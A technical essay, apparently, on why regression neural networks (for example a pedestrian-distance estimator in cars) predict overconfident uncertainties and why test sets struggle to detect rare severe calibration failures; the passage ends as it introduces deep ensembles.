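Neither study isolates a small σ as the cause of an accident. Doing so would be difficult because investigators would need the logged μ and σ, and would have to show that a larger σ would have changed how the vehicle acted. There is also evidence that systems of this kind can be very reliable. The preface to the NASA handbook says that nobody has ever attributed a failure to an extended Kalman filter in dozens of Gemini and Apollo-era missions, well over one hundred Space Shuttle missions and numerous robotic missions. Those missions depended on filters whose covariances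 engineers had carefully analysed and tuned, and that work is much harder to do for a network that processes camera images.

### What standards ask for

The handbook recommends that a filter maintain an accurate covariance matrix, because both the weights and the gate depend on it. This is recommended practice for spacecraft, not a certification requirement.

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers and the main standards of the time relevant to machine learning in cars and aircraft. It found no published standard that dealt specifically with certifying machine learning. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles, but a network that outputs 30 m with σ = 0.1 m hasn't malfunctioned in that sense. The newer ISO/PAS 21448 fits the problem better because it addresses hazards that occur without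 any fault, but according to Tambon and colleagues it offered no strict criteria for uncertainty. Their review describes the situation in 2021, when standards bodies were already working on documents specific to AI.

A useful requirement would have to constrain more than average coverage. It could, for instance, limit the number of pedestrians who are both more than 5 m and more than 5σ nearer than predicted, which is the joint count from the previous section.

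### When caution costs more

Engineers have long preferred to overestimate σ. *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid (MEE) Problems* (2010) says that they typically overestimate covariances because models are never perfect. Fusion gives them good reason to do so. If a network with typical errors of 0.5 m is fused with the 1 m radar, the RMSE is 0.45 m when the network outputs the correct σ. If it outputs σ = 5 m instead, the fusion ignores most of the network's information, but the RMSE is 0.96 m, still slightly better than the radar alone. If the typical error is 5 m and the network outputs σ = 0.5 m, the RMSE is 4.0 m, four times that of the radar alone.

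Too large a σ can also be dangerous in other components, so inflating every σ is no substitute for estimating it accurately. If the network outputs σ = 5 m for everyone, the braking rule above stops the car for anyone with a predicted distance below 40 m. Needless braking can cause rear-end collisions, and drivers may learn to ignore constant alerts. A large σ in the tracking filter also weakens the gate. If the filter's estimate is correctly 12 m but has σ = 8 m, the filter accepts the network's 30 m reading with σ = 0.1 m and moves its estimate almost all the way to 30 m.

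Average calibration is enough for many uses. A shop that forecasts demand for 10,000 products mainly needs to know how often it will run out of stock. If its 95% limits hold for about 95% of products, an occasional extreme miss only loses it some sales. Average calibration is also enough for a wing designer who simulates every selected design before building it, because a confidently wrong prediction then wastes only one simulation.

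## Why do trained networks predict small variances where their errors are large?

A network learns σ from its errors on the training cases, and these can be much smaller than its errors on new cases. Write v for σ² and e for the error y − μ. The Gaussian NLL for one case is then ½ log v + e²/(2v), and its derivative with respect to v is

∂NLL/∂v = (v − e²)/(2v²)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted variance v is negative when v is smaller than the squared error e² and positive when v is larger, so the loss is lowest at v = e². If the network outputs the same v for many cases, the best v is their mean squared error.

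This loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but only those in the training data. If a training image shows a child 12 m away and the network outputs 30 m with σ = 0.1 m, the derivative of the loss with respect to σ² is about −1.6 million, so training strongly pushes σ up. The remaining confident errors are therefore mostly on inputs where the training errors were small or where there were no training cases.

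### Training errors that are too small

A large network can fit almost every training target, including the noise. Suppose the noise in the distances has a standard deviation of 1 m, but the network matches the training distances to within about 0.1 m. The NLL is then lowest near σ = 0.1 m. On new pedestrians the RMSE is at least 1 m, so a typical |r| is about 10.

If the network fits a training case perfectly, its loss on that case reduces to log σ, which falls without limit as σ approaches zero. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves that the NLL has no finite minimiser when μ and σ can be arbitrarily flexible. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for complicated functions to the loss. The paper shows that the penalty must apply to both μ and σ. If only μ is restricted, even a nearly flat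 curve may pass exactly through one training target, and σ can shrink to zero there.

The right amount of regularisation is hard to find. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) reports that even a tiny penalty on μ can push a network to the opposite extreme, where it predicts a constant μ and uses σ to model all the variation as noise. Useful settings lie in a fairly narrow region between the two extremes, and the 2025 paper found that results varied substantially between repeated runs.

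Results in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the predicted σ can be many times too small. They trained networks with the Gaussian NLL to predict ten properties of small molecules from the QM9 dataset. For one of these properties, an energy level, the average test NLL was 281. Multiplying every predicted variance by a single constant, chosen on held-out data, reduced it to −1.94. That drop implies that σ was roughly 24 times too small, though this factor is very approximate because the 281 is an average over three runs with a standard error of 173. For a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the NLL fell from 27.4 to 3.37, which implies a factor of about 7.

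The collapse did not happen on every dataset. On two tabular datasets the same correction made little difference, which Jordahn and colleagues attribute to stopping training before the networks overfitted. A network can also be overconfident without σ collapsing. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* describes a network that predicted the sale prices of buildings from only 372 cases with 107 features each. Between iterations 750 and 2,000 of training, the mean squared error fell from 5.87 to 2.57, while the average predicted variance stayed at about 0.8.

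### Missing information about σ

A network may also lack the information it needs to predict σ. Jordahn and colleagues illustrate this with a target whose mean depends only on one feature, x₁, and whose noise depends only on another, x₂. Predicting the mean doesn't require x₂, so a network trained to do that may discard x₂ before its later layers. A variance output attached to those layers then can't distinguish noisy cases from clean ones. In our example, x₂ might be whether a van hides part of the pedestrian.

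A classifier has some protection against overconfident errors because, if its output changes smoothly, it has to pass through uncertain values between one class and another. But a regression network outputs μ and σ separately, so μ can change smoothly from 10 m to 30 m while σ stays tiny throughout.

Jordahn and colleagues tested whether the last layer had lost the information. They froze networks trained only to predict the mean and fitted new variance outputs on held-out data. Linear outputs did worse on the last layer than on the best intermediate layer. But a small network added to the last layer closed the gap fully for 10 of 13 prediction tasks, so in most cases the information was still there in a form that a linear output couldn't use. The information seemed to be truly lost in only two tasks.

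The "faithful" training method, which Stirn and co-authors proposed in 2023, seems especially vulnerable to this problem. It prevents the variance output from influencing the layers it shares with the mean. On QM9, Jordahn and colleagues found that the method's more confident predictions had larger errors. They suspect, but did not establish, that missing information is the cause.

### Hard cases lose their influence on μ

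The NLL also affects how the network learns μ. Its derivative with respect to μ is

∂NLL/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ²

If the loss were the squared error (y − μ)²/2, the derivative would be just μ − y, so cases with larger errors would have more influence. Dividing by σ² can reverse this. If σ matches the size of the error, an error of 0.1 m gives a gradient of size 10, while an error of 10 m gives one of 0.1.

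*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can prevent a network from learning a simple sine curve with very little noise. A network trained on the squared error learned the curve in about 100,000 updates, but one trained on the NLL had still not learned it after 10 million. The NLL network first predicted roughly a straight line, with a σ large enough to account for the errors. When part of the curve started to fit, σ shrank there and those cases dominated the gradient. The effect is the same as training on the squared error while drawing cases with probability proportional to 1/σ². In the badly fitted part of the curve, the probability of drawing each case fell from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵.

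They found the same pattern when they trained networks to predict how an object moves after a robot acts on it. The NLL led the network to treat the most important cases, those in which objects interacted physically, as noise. Kendall and Gal saw the reduced weight on apparently noisy cases as protection against bad labels, but it helps only if those cases really are noise.

Seitzer and colleagues propose a modified loss, the β-NLL, which multiplies the loss of each case by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for μ becomes

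(μ − y)/σ^(2−2β)

With β = 0 this loss is the ordinary NLL, and with β = 1 the network learns the mean as it would from the squared error. They recommend β = 0.5, which reduced the RMSE from 0.0192 to 0.0064 on the simpler of two robotics tasks and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 on the harder one.

Later papers differ on how common the problem is. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same gradient and argues that a large σ² suppresses learning when some target values are rare. *CAAL* (2026), a paper on atmospheric data, also describes weaker learning in noisy regions, but *Halo* (2026) reports that learning a separate spread for each case improved the point forecasts. Jordahn and colleagues generally saw no such problem when they trained until the mean stopped improving. For the energy level mentioned above, the mean absolute error was 25.4 with the NLL, 25.3 with the β-NLL and 26.6 with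 a constant variance.

Jordahn and colleagues suggest that others may have stopped training when the validation NLL was best, before the mean had converged. That may explain some of the earlier results, but not the sine curve, where 10 million updates were not enough. The β-NLL doesn't prevent σ from collapsing either. In their experiments on the same energy level, its test NLL before rescaling was 62.

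By itself, this mechanism produces large errors with a large σ, so a braking rule can still respond to them. But a network that treats children as noisy examples of adults may never learn to estimate their distances correctly.

### Outliers in the training data

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and a share ε of the training targets is also off by a constant Δ. If nothing in the input indicates which targets are off, the best the network can do with a Gaussian is to match the mean and variance of the mixture:

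fitted mean = true mean + εΔ

fitted variance = σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

With σ = 1 m, Δ = 10 m and ε = 2%, the fitted standard deviation is √2.96, or about 1.7 m. This is too wide for 98% of cases and far too narrow for the other 2%. The table shows what happens for other shares, assuming that the test data contain the same share of outliers as the training data:

| Share of outliers | Fitted σ | r of a typical outlier | Coverage of 90% intervals |
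|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.05 m | 9.5 | 91% |
| 2% | 1.72 m | 5.7 | 97% |
| 10% | 3.16 m | 2.8 | 90% |

In the last row, the coverage exactly matches the stated level, but the intervals contain nearly all the ordinary cases and none of the outliers. In the middle row, the network looks underconfident. Shrinking every σ until the coverage fell to 90% would reduce σ to about 1.1 m and raise the outliers' r from 5.7 to about 9.

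How much this matters depends on why the targets are outliers. If they are labelling mistakes that don't occur in deployment, the network merely predicts too large a variance, apart from a small shift in μ. If they are the correct distances of children whom the network can't distinguish from adults, it will be overconfident about every child.

A more flexible network may memorise the outliers instead of averaging over them. If it fits a wrong label exactly, its training error on that example is zero, and σ can shrink there. A new pedestrian who looks very similar to the mislabelled one may then get the same wrong distance with a tiny σ. So a labelling mistake can make σ too large or too small, depending on how closely the network fits the training data.

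### Outliers missing from the training data

When ε = 0, the fitted σ is 1 m, and a new case that is off by 10 m has r = 10. Without a training error for such cases, the loss does not directly constrain σ there, so σ depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) demonstrates this with a small network trained on a simple dataset. When the network output the usual μ and σ², the predicted variance collapsed away from the training data. When it instead output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), which are another way to specify a Gaussian, the variance stayed roughly constant. Both networks minimised the NLL and neither had data from the new region, so the difference came from the choice of outputs.

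Networks sometimes do predict larger variances for unfamiliar inputs. Jordahn and colleagues trained networks on QM9 and compared the variances they predicted for QM9 molecules and for molecules from another dataset, Alchemy. With the ordinary NLL, a random Alchemy molecule had a larger predicted variance than a random QM9 molecule with a probability of 68% to 93%, depending on the property. This is useful for flagging unfamiliar molecules, but it doesn't establish that their predicted variances are large enough for the errors.

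### Heavy-tailed and mixture outputs

One response to outliers is to replace the Gaussian with a distribution that has heavier tails. The Student-t distribution has a centre μ, a scale s and a number of degrees of freedom k, with smaller k giving heavier tails. Its negative log-likelihood is

log s + ((k + 1)/2) log(1 + e²/(ks²)) + constant

For large errors, this loss grows only logarithmically, so a single outlier has much less influence on μ and s. With k = 4 and s = 1 m, an error of 1 m gives a gradient for μ of size 1, and an error of 10 m gives 0.48. For a Gaussian with σ = 1 m, the 10 m error would give 10.

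The Student-t also assigns a higher probability to large errors. With k = 4, an error of at least 10s has about a 1 in 1,800 chance, whereas an error of at least 10σ is practically impossible under a Gaussian. In tests by Seitzer and colleagues, the Student-t was statistically tied for the best likelihood on 10 of 12 standard datasets, compared with 3 for the Gaussian NLL. Each was tied for the best RMSE on 5 datasets, so the Student-t improved the predicted distribution but not the accuracy.

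However, this distribution assumes that large errors are equally likely on both sides of μ. If k is fixed, it also assumes that they are equally common, relative to s, for every input. A network could represent children's distances as rare tail errors and still output a narrow central interval for each child. As we saw earlier, robustness also reduces the influence of correct but unusual cases. The distribution doesn't prevent variance overfitting either, because if e = 0, the loss is log s plus a constant, which again falls without limit as s shrinks.

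A Gaussian mixture can describe the outliers explicitly. The network outputs several means, standard deviations and weights:

p(y | x) = Σ wⱼ N(y; μⱼ, σⱼ²)

For the example with ε = 2%, a mixture of two components is enough to represent the data exactly, with 98% of the probability around one distance and 2% around another that differs from it by 10 m. If the second distance is shorter, a braking rule that uses the 1% quantile would respond to it. A rule that uses only the overall mean and variance would gain nothing from the mixture, because the single Gaussian has the same mean and variance.

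A mixture needs enough training examples to learn the second component's location and weight. Any component can collapse onto a training target that it fits perfectly, so mixtures also need regularisation. For a kind of outlier that never occurred in training, the network has no basis for adding a component in the right place.

### Evidential regression

A Student-t distribution arises when a Gaussian's own variance is uncertain. Deep evidential regression, which Sicking and colleagues credit to Amini and co-authors in 2020, builds on this idea. The network outputs four numbers m, n, a and b, which describe a distribution over μ and σ². It assumes that σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters a and b, and that μ, given σ², is normally distributed around m with variance σ²/n. For a > 1, the uncertainty then splits into two parts:

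expected noise = b/(a − 1)

uncertainty about μ = b/(n(a − 1))

The method is appealing because one network, run once, outputs both an aleatoric and an epistemic variance, but the likelihood doesn't determine how the total variance is split between them. The predictive distribution for y is a Student-t with 2a degrees of freedom and a squared scale of b(1 + n)/(an), so different values of b and n can give the same predictions. With a = 2, the values b = 1 and n = 1 give a noise variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 1, while b = 1.8 and n = 9 give 1.8 and 0.2. Both have a total variance of 2 and the same likelihood for every possible target. The method adds a penalty that makes n and a smaller where errors are large, but the split then also depends on the strength of the penalty, which a developer has to choose.

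A more general criticism applies to any network that estimates its own epistemic uncertainty directly. Foglia and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Bengs and co-authors that no loss rewards reliable estimates of this uncertainty. Foglia and colleagues also prove that a model trained with one target per input can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty without assumptions about the data.

Their own method requires two independent targets for each input. The network predicts the first target, then predicts the second with the first as an additional input. If the network is calibrated for such pairs, any correlation between its two predictions measures how much it has failed to distinguish different inputs. This suits laboratory experiments that researchers can repeat. The method is much harder to apply to pedestrian distances, because measuring the same pedestrian's distance twice doesn't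 provide an independent target. We would need a second person who produced the same image, possibly at a different distance.

### Networks that agree on a wrong answer

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles estimate ignorance from disagreement instead, but training on the squared error reduces disagreement. Each step of dropout training uses a random sub-network. For one training case, Sicking and colleagues write the expected squared error over the sub-networks as

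average of (f − y)² = (average f − y)² + variance of f

where f is a sub-network's prediction. Suppose five sub-networks predict 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 m for a pedestrian at 30 m. Their average is exactly right, but the loss is still 2 m², all of it from the variance. Training therefore pushes all five predictions towards 30 m.

This is reasonable if the spread between sub-networks is meant to represent only epistemic uncertainty, which should be small where training data are plentiful. But then the spread doesn't reflect the noise in the data. Sicking and colleagues instead change the loss so that the spread matches that noise.

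Venkatesh and Thiagarajan (2019), in *Heteroscedastic Calibration of Uncertainty Estimators in Deep Learning*, report an extreme case in which ordinary dropout predicted too small a spread. They summed the gaps between stated and observed coverage at six levels from 10% to 99%. On a dataset of car fuel consumption, dropout's total gap was 3.0. Intervals that never contained the true value would have scored 3.49, so dropout's intervals contained it only about 8% of the time on average. They then trained with the dropout variance in the Gaussian NLL, which penalises a spread that is too small for the training errors. This lowered the total gap to 0.52 there and improved calibration on seven of eight datasets, but the method still relies on the training errors being representative.

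The networks in an ensemble usually share the same data and architecture, so they can make the same mistake even though they train separately and no term in the loss directly forces them to agree. The child in the first section, for example, is 20 m away but looks as tall as an adult at 30 m. If five networks predict 29.8, 29.9, 30.0, 30.1 and 30.2 m, each with σ = 0.5 m, the ensemble outputs 30 m with σ = 0.52 m. Its r is about −19, compared with −20 for a single network.

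More generally, suppose the errors of the M networks have mean zero and variance s², and any two of them have correlation ρ. Then we have

expected squared error of the average = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

expected variance between networks = s²(1 − ρ)(M − 1)/M

With five networks whose errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, the expected squared error of their average prediction is 0.6s² and their expected disagreement (the variance of their predictions around that average) is 0.4s², where s² is the expected squared error of a single network. The disagreement is then a fairly good guide to the error. With ρ = 0.9, the two values are 0.92s² and 0.08s², and a σ based on the disagreement is about 3.4 times too small. Adding more networks hardly helps, because the shared part of the error remains.

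An ensemble can be overconfident even when its networks disagree more the further they extrapolate. Suppose a target rises with a slope of 1 throughout the training data but stays constant beyond them. Five networks extrapolate with slopes of 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1. Ten units beyond the data, their average is wrong by 10 and their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.7. A hundred units beyond, the error is 100 and the standard deviation is 7. The error is about 14 times the standard deviation at both distances.

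## Can a test set show how often this happens?

Suppose a network makes a severe overconfident error for one pedestrian in 10,000, where "severe" means the person is both more than 5 m and more than 5σ nearer than predicted. A test set of 5,000 pedestrians then contains no such error with probability 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. Finding none is therefore only weak evidence that the network's true rate of severe errors is below one in 10,000.

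If failures occur independently with probability p, a test set of n cases contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so zero failures in n cases bound the failure rate at roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 cases with no failures. If one failure turns up, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases, and with two failures to about 63,000. Collecting more than the minimum is wise, because even a network with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 cases.

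Few test sets are that large. *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Models* (Sluijterman, 2025) lists the ten data sets commonly used to compare uncertainty estimates in regression. With the usual 10% held out for testing, only one, a collection of 515,345 songs, leaves more than 30,000 test cases. The smallest, on sailing yachts, leaves about 31, so even a test with no failures would only bound the failure rate at about 9%. Bertoni and colleagues tested on 1,932 pedestrians from KITTI, which could at best have bounded the rate at about 1 in 640.

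The bound also assumes independent cases. If 30,000 video frames show 1,500 pedestrians for 20 frames each, and the network repeats its errors from frame to frame, the evidence is closer to 1,500 independent cases, and the bound is closer to 1 in 500. Label errors also matter at such low rates. If one label in 1,000 is badly wrong, 30,000 cases contain about 30 bad labels, so a person has to check every apparent failure before counting it. The result applies only to the network tested, so the evaluator has to restart the count after retraining.

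Counting needs fewer assumptions than a calibration score. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), which is not specific to regression, cites a proof that some continuous patterns of miscalibration make the calibration error impossible to estimate from a finite sample. But counting discards most of the information in the residuals, because it treats a case with |r| = 4.9 the same as one with |r| = 0. Averages of squared residuals use the size of every residual, so we might hope they need less data.

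### Two checks that should agree

Pernot's 2024 study of heavy tails gives reason to doubt that a test set can show this. He compared two checks of average calibration on nine published data sets from chemistry and materials science. The first compares the mean squared error with the mean predicted variance, as the ENCE does within each bin, and the relative gap between them should be 0. The second is the mean squared normalised residual, which should be 1. Both values follow from the assumption that each error has mean zero and variance equal to the predicted variance.

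Pernot used the bootstrap to judge whether a deviation could be due to chance. This method draws thousands of new sets of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, and recomputes the statistic each time. The spread of the results gives a 95% interval. He accepted a data set as calibrated if the interval contained the ideal value. The two checks gave conflicting verdicts on five of the nine data sets:

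| Data set and model | Relative gap (ideal: 0) | Mean squared normalised residual (ideal: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Perovskites, random forest | −0.04, accepted | 0.89, rejected |
| Diffusion, linear model | −0.01, accepted | 1.12, rejected |
| Perovskites, linear model | 0.06, accepted | 1.23, rejected |
| Perovskites, Gaussian process | 0.09, rejected | 0.98, accepted |
| Molecular energies, neural networks | −0.26, rejected | 0.97, accepted |

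A negative gap or a mean square above 1 indicates overconfidence. For the linear model of perovskites (a family of crystals), the gap suggests that σ is slightly too large, but the mean square suggests that it is about 10% too small.

In three of the five rows the conflict is slight, because the rejected interval missed the ideal value by only about 0.001, but the two conflicts for linear models are clear. In a larger collection that Pernot added later, the two checks agreed on only 14 of 33 data sets, even though a correction after training had already tuned the mean squared normalised residual towards 1.

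Most of these models are not deep networks. Six of the original nine data sets come from random forests, linear models and Gaussian processes, and all 33 later ones come from random forests. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the checks than about how often deep networks are overconfident.

### Why the averages are unreliable

A single case can make the two checks disagree, because a few large terms can dominate a mean of squares. Suppose 1,000 predictions have σ = 1 m and one more has σ = 100 m. That prediction raises the mean predicted variance from 1 to about 11 m², but its |r| is probably small, so it hardly affects the mean squared normalised residual.

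Pernot tested this explanation by removing the cases with the largest σ, up to 10% of each data set, and recomputing both statistics. On three of the nine data sets, the relative gap moved outside its original 95% interval, while the mean squared normalised residual never did. This supports his preference for normalised residuals. Removing the top 5% brought the conclusions from the two statistics closer together on those three data sets. It did not do so for the random forest and the Gaussian process on perovskites, where the errors have very heavy tails and neither check is trustworthy.

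Deep networks can have such errors too. *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology* (2025) reports the excess kurtosis of the errors, a measure of tail weight that is 0 for a Gaussian. It was about 34 for a standard measure of roughness and 176 for a measure of roundness. These values describe raw errors, not normalised residuals, so they don't establish overconfidence. They do make the mean squared error hard to estimate. With excess kurtosis κ, its relative standard error on M cases is

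√((κ + 2)/M)

With κ = 176, a test set needs 89 times as many cases as it would with Gaussian errors to reach the same precision. The true multiple is even higher if the test set happens to lack the largest errors, because the estimate of κ is then too low as well.

The bootstrap has the same limitation. It can only redraw cases already in the test set, so it can't account for failures that aren't in it. Suppose one case in 10,000 has |r| = 200 and all others are perfectly calibrated. The true mean squared normalised residual is 5. But a test set of 5,000 cases probably contains no such failure, in which case the estimate is about 1 and the bootstrap interval runs from about 0.96 to 1.04, which is narrow but excludes the true value.

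Pernot measured how often this happens with smoother heavy tails. For each setting, he generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 5,000 cases, all perfectly calibrated, so a 95% interval should have accepted about 950 of them. When the normalised residuals were Gaussian, the intervals for their mean square accepted about 95%, however much σ varied between cases. When the residuals followed a Student-t distribution with fewer than six degrees of freedom, the acceptance rate began to fall for both statistics, and in the worst case, with 2.1 degrees of freedom, it was about 65%. The intervals were too narrow because most samples didn't contain enough of the extreme values that determine the mean.

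Student-t distributions fitted to the real residuals show that this range is realistic. The fit gave about four degrees of freedom for the neural networks that predict molecular energies. For two other networks, which predict how a molecule divides between oil and water, the fits gave 3.7 and 20. Judging by the data set names, the first was trained on 10,000 molecules and the second on 150,000, so more data may have made the tail lighter, but this is a single comparison.

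### Accepted with a mean square of 820

A bootstrap interval can also be too wide to reject anything. One of the 33 later data sets, on the elastic properties of materials, has a mean squared normalised residual of about 820. It still passed the check because the interval was wide enough to include 1.

Pernot traces the value to five outlying errors among 5,905 cases. If the five contributed equally, each had |r| of nearly 1,000. About 37% of bootstrap samples leave out any particular case. If one of the five contributes most of the mean square, the samples without it have a far smaller mean square, while others include it two or three times, so the bootstrap interval is extremely wide.

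The same data set also failed the comparison of the mean squared error with the mean predicted variance, but for the opposite reason, as σ was about 10% too large on average. Together, the two statistics imply that σ for the five outliers was typically less than a thirtieth of the root mean variance, because a larger σ would have required errors too big for the observed mean squared error. The model was slightly cautious apart from these overconfident outliers, and an evaluator who looked only at whether each test rejected the data set would not have found them.

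The number of independent cases may also be smaller than the number of entries. The concrete data set in the same collection has 5,150 entries, exactly five times the 1,030 that Sluijterman lists for the concrete benchmark. This suggests that many materials appear five times, with predictions from different training runs. If so, the five outliers could come from a single material. Only two of the 33 data sets have more than 30,000 entries, and if each material appears five times, neither would contain 30,000 different materials.

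### Screening by skewness

Pernot recommends checking for heavy tails before trusting either statistic. He uses a measure of skewness, the asymmetry of a distribution, that is less sensitive to outliers than the usual one:

skewness = (mean − median) / (average distance from the median)

The Groeneveld–Meeden skewness lies between −1 and 1, and is 0.64 for the squares of Gaussian residuals. If it exceeds 0.8 for the squared errors or the squared normalised residuals, the calibration statistic computed from them is questionable. The limit for the predicted variances is 0.6, and it applies only when comparing mean squared error with mean variance. Pernot calls these limits indicative because they come from simulations that used particular distribution shapes. Only six of the 33 data sets met the limits for both predicted variances and squared errors.

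The rule would catch the case of ten pedestrians with r = −20 among 1,000, where the skewness of r² is 0.93. With only one such pedestrian, the skewness is about 0.75, which passes. The rule also cannot detect failures that are absent from the test set. A skewness below the limit makes the average more trustworthy, but it does not bound rare failures.

Pernot suggests three options for data sets that exceed the limits. Developers can repeatedly add the cases with the largest errors and uncertainties to the training data until the tails shrink. This improves the model, but the evaluator then needs new test cases. If the tails persist, evaluators may have to give up formal tests and judge calibration from plots. The third option, which Pernot considers the most promising, is to replace standard deviations with prediction intervals or full distributions.

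### Interval checks and bins

He tried the interval option in a follow-up, *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*. If the normalised residuals follow a Student-t distribution with variance 1 and more than three degrees of freedom, the interval μ ± 1.96σ contains between 94.5% and 95.5% of the true values. Evaluators can therefore test its coverage without knowing how heavy the tails are. Using the interval reduced the number of untestable data sets from 16 to 10, out of 33. The five that failed had coverage slightly above 95%, at most 97%.

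But because this check barely depends on the tails, it also provides little information about them. A Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and variance 1 has 95.0% coverage, the same as a Gaussian, but |r| exceeds 5 about once in 475 cases, compared with once in 1.7 million for the Gaussian. The method also works only at the 95% level. At one standard deviation, none of the 33 data sets had the expected coverage.

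The follow-up also sorted the cases in each of the 18 data sets that passed into 20 bins by σ, and found few bins with clearly wrong coverage. In a data set on superconductors, four of the 20 bins failed. However, small bins make this check lenient. One data set has only about 100 cases per bin, and a bin of that size passes even if its observed coverage is 91%.

Since even a perfectly calibrated model doesn't score zero on the ENCE, evaluators can simulate the score such a model would get. They keep the real σ values, draw artificial errors with those standard deviations, and average the score over many repetitions. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, shows that the simulated ENCE depends too much on whether the artificial errors are Gaussian or heavy-tailed. He advises trying both, and not using the ENCE for validation if the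 two simulated scores differ by more than chance would explain.

This helps explain why Wibbeke and colleagues recommended the ENCE despite Pernot's warnings. Their controlled tests used Gaussian errors, for which the ENCE may well be dependable, but a network with rare, severe failures doesn't have Gaussian errors.

More recent work addresses the uncertainty of the checks themselves. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for optical pulse sensors, gives the same warning about the choice of bins. According to *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets* (2026), evaluators rarely account formally for the chance variation of observed coverage. The paper proposes a Bayesian method that estimates the whole curve of observed against stated coverage, along with the curve's uncertainty, and can test one-sided claims, such as that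 the intervals are not too narrow. Such a method still needs many cases. For a single coverage level with a uniform prior, zero misses in n cases again give an upper limit of about 3/n on the miss rate.

### Extrapolating from moderate errors

Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate the rate of errors larger than any in the test set. For many distributions, the part beyond a high threshold u has approximately the same form:

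P(|r| > u + x) ≈ P(|r| > u) · (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β and the shape ξ are estimated from the cases just beyond the threshold. A larger ξ means a heavier tail, and a Student-t distribution with k degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/k.

Suppose 50 of 5,000 test cases have |r| > 4, and the fit gives β = 1 and ξ = 0.3. The estimated rate of |r| > 20 is then about 1 in 35,000. But 50 cases determine ξ only to within about ±0.2, and with β fixed, the rate is 1 in 1.4 million at ξ = 0.1 and 1 in 8,100 at ξ = 0.5. The method can therefore rarely show that a tail is safe, though it is useful for identifying a dangerously heavy one.

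Extrapolation also assumes that the extreme errors belong to the same tail as the moderate ones. If a network's residuals are Gaussian for adults but it places every small child ten metres too far away, the moderate errors on adults contain no information about the errors on children. Extrapolating from a test set without children would put the failure rate near zero.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, argue that existing checks are ill-suited to the tails of forecasts, and define calibration for extreme outcomes. This matters for floods or heatwaves, where the outcome y is itself extreme. When a child is 12 m from a car, the distance is ordinary and only the normalised residual r is extreme, so an evaluator would have to apply the definition to r instead of y.

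### Looking for failures on purpose

If evaluators suspect which cases are dangerous, they can collect more of them. Suppose partly hidden children make up 0.1% of pedestrians, and the network fails badly on 10% of them and on nobody else. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so a random test set of 5,000 pedestrians has a 61% chance of containing no failures, as before. But a test set of 100 partly hidden children would produce about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1 in 30,000.

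To estimate the overall rate, the evaluator multiplies the group's failure rate by its share of all pedestrians. The estimate is reliable only if that share is known and the sampled children are typical of the group. If partly hidden children make up 0.5% of pedestrians and the evaluator assumed 0.1%, the true rate is five times the estimate. Sampling this group also doesn't bound the failure rate for other pedestrians. Unless there is another reason to trust the network on ordinary pedestrians, the evaluator still needs about 30,000 cases without a failure to show that the network fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them.

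*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) tested several algorithms on yes-or-no predictions with generated data and scored the far ends of the input range separately. Calibration there was poor unless the true pattern happened to match the way the algorithm extrapolated. The average score over all cases did not necessarily reflect this poor calibration, because few cases lay at the ends.

A stress test searches for inputs that make the network fail, for example by adding fog to an image or moving a pedestrian behind a van. One confirmed failure shows that a problem exists, but the number of failures found doesn't estimate how often they happen on the road, because it depends on how the tester searched. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a failure if there were one. Testers can check this by planting known faults in a network and seeing whether the search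 finds them.

Simulation can supply both the rare cases and their exact labels. Sluijterman proposes it for another reason, that good coverage on one test set can hide very poor coverage for individual inputs. An evaluator who knows the function that generates the data can draw many new targets for the same input and measure coverage there directly, whereas each real pedestrian provides only one error. A simulator can also easily produce 30,000 or 3 million images, but the 3/n bound then applies to failures in the simulated street. To apply it to a real street, we have to assume that the simulator includes the situations in which the network fails and produces them about as often as they occur on real streets.

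## How well calibrated are deep ensembles and dropout networks?

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both estimate uncertainty from several predictions for the same input. Ensembles score better on average in most published comparisons. There is much less evidence about how either method performs in its worst cases, and that evidence isn't reassuring.

### The two algorithms

To build a deep ensemble, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train M networks separately with the Gaussian NLL, each on the full training set, as described in the first section. For a new input, they combine the networks' outputs μₘ and σₘ² as follows:

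μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

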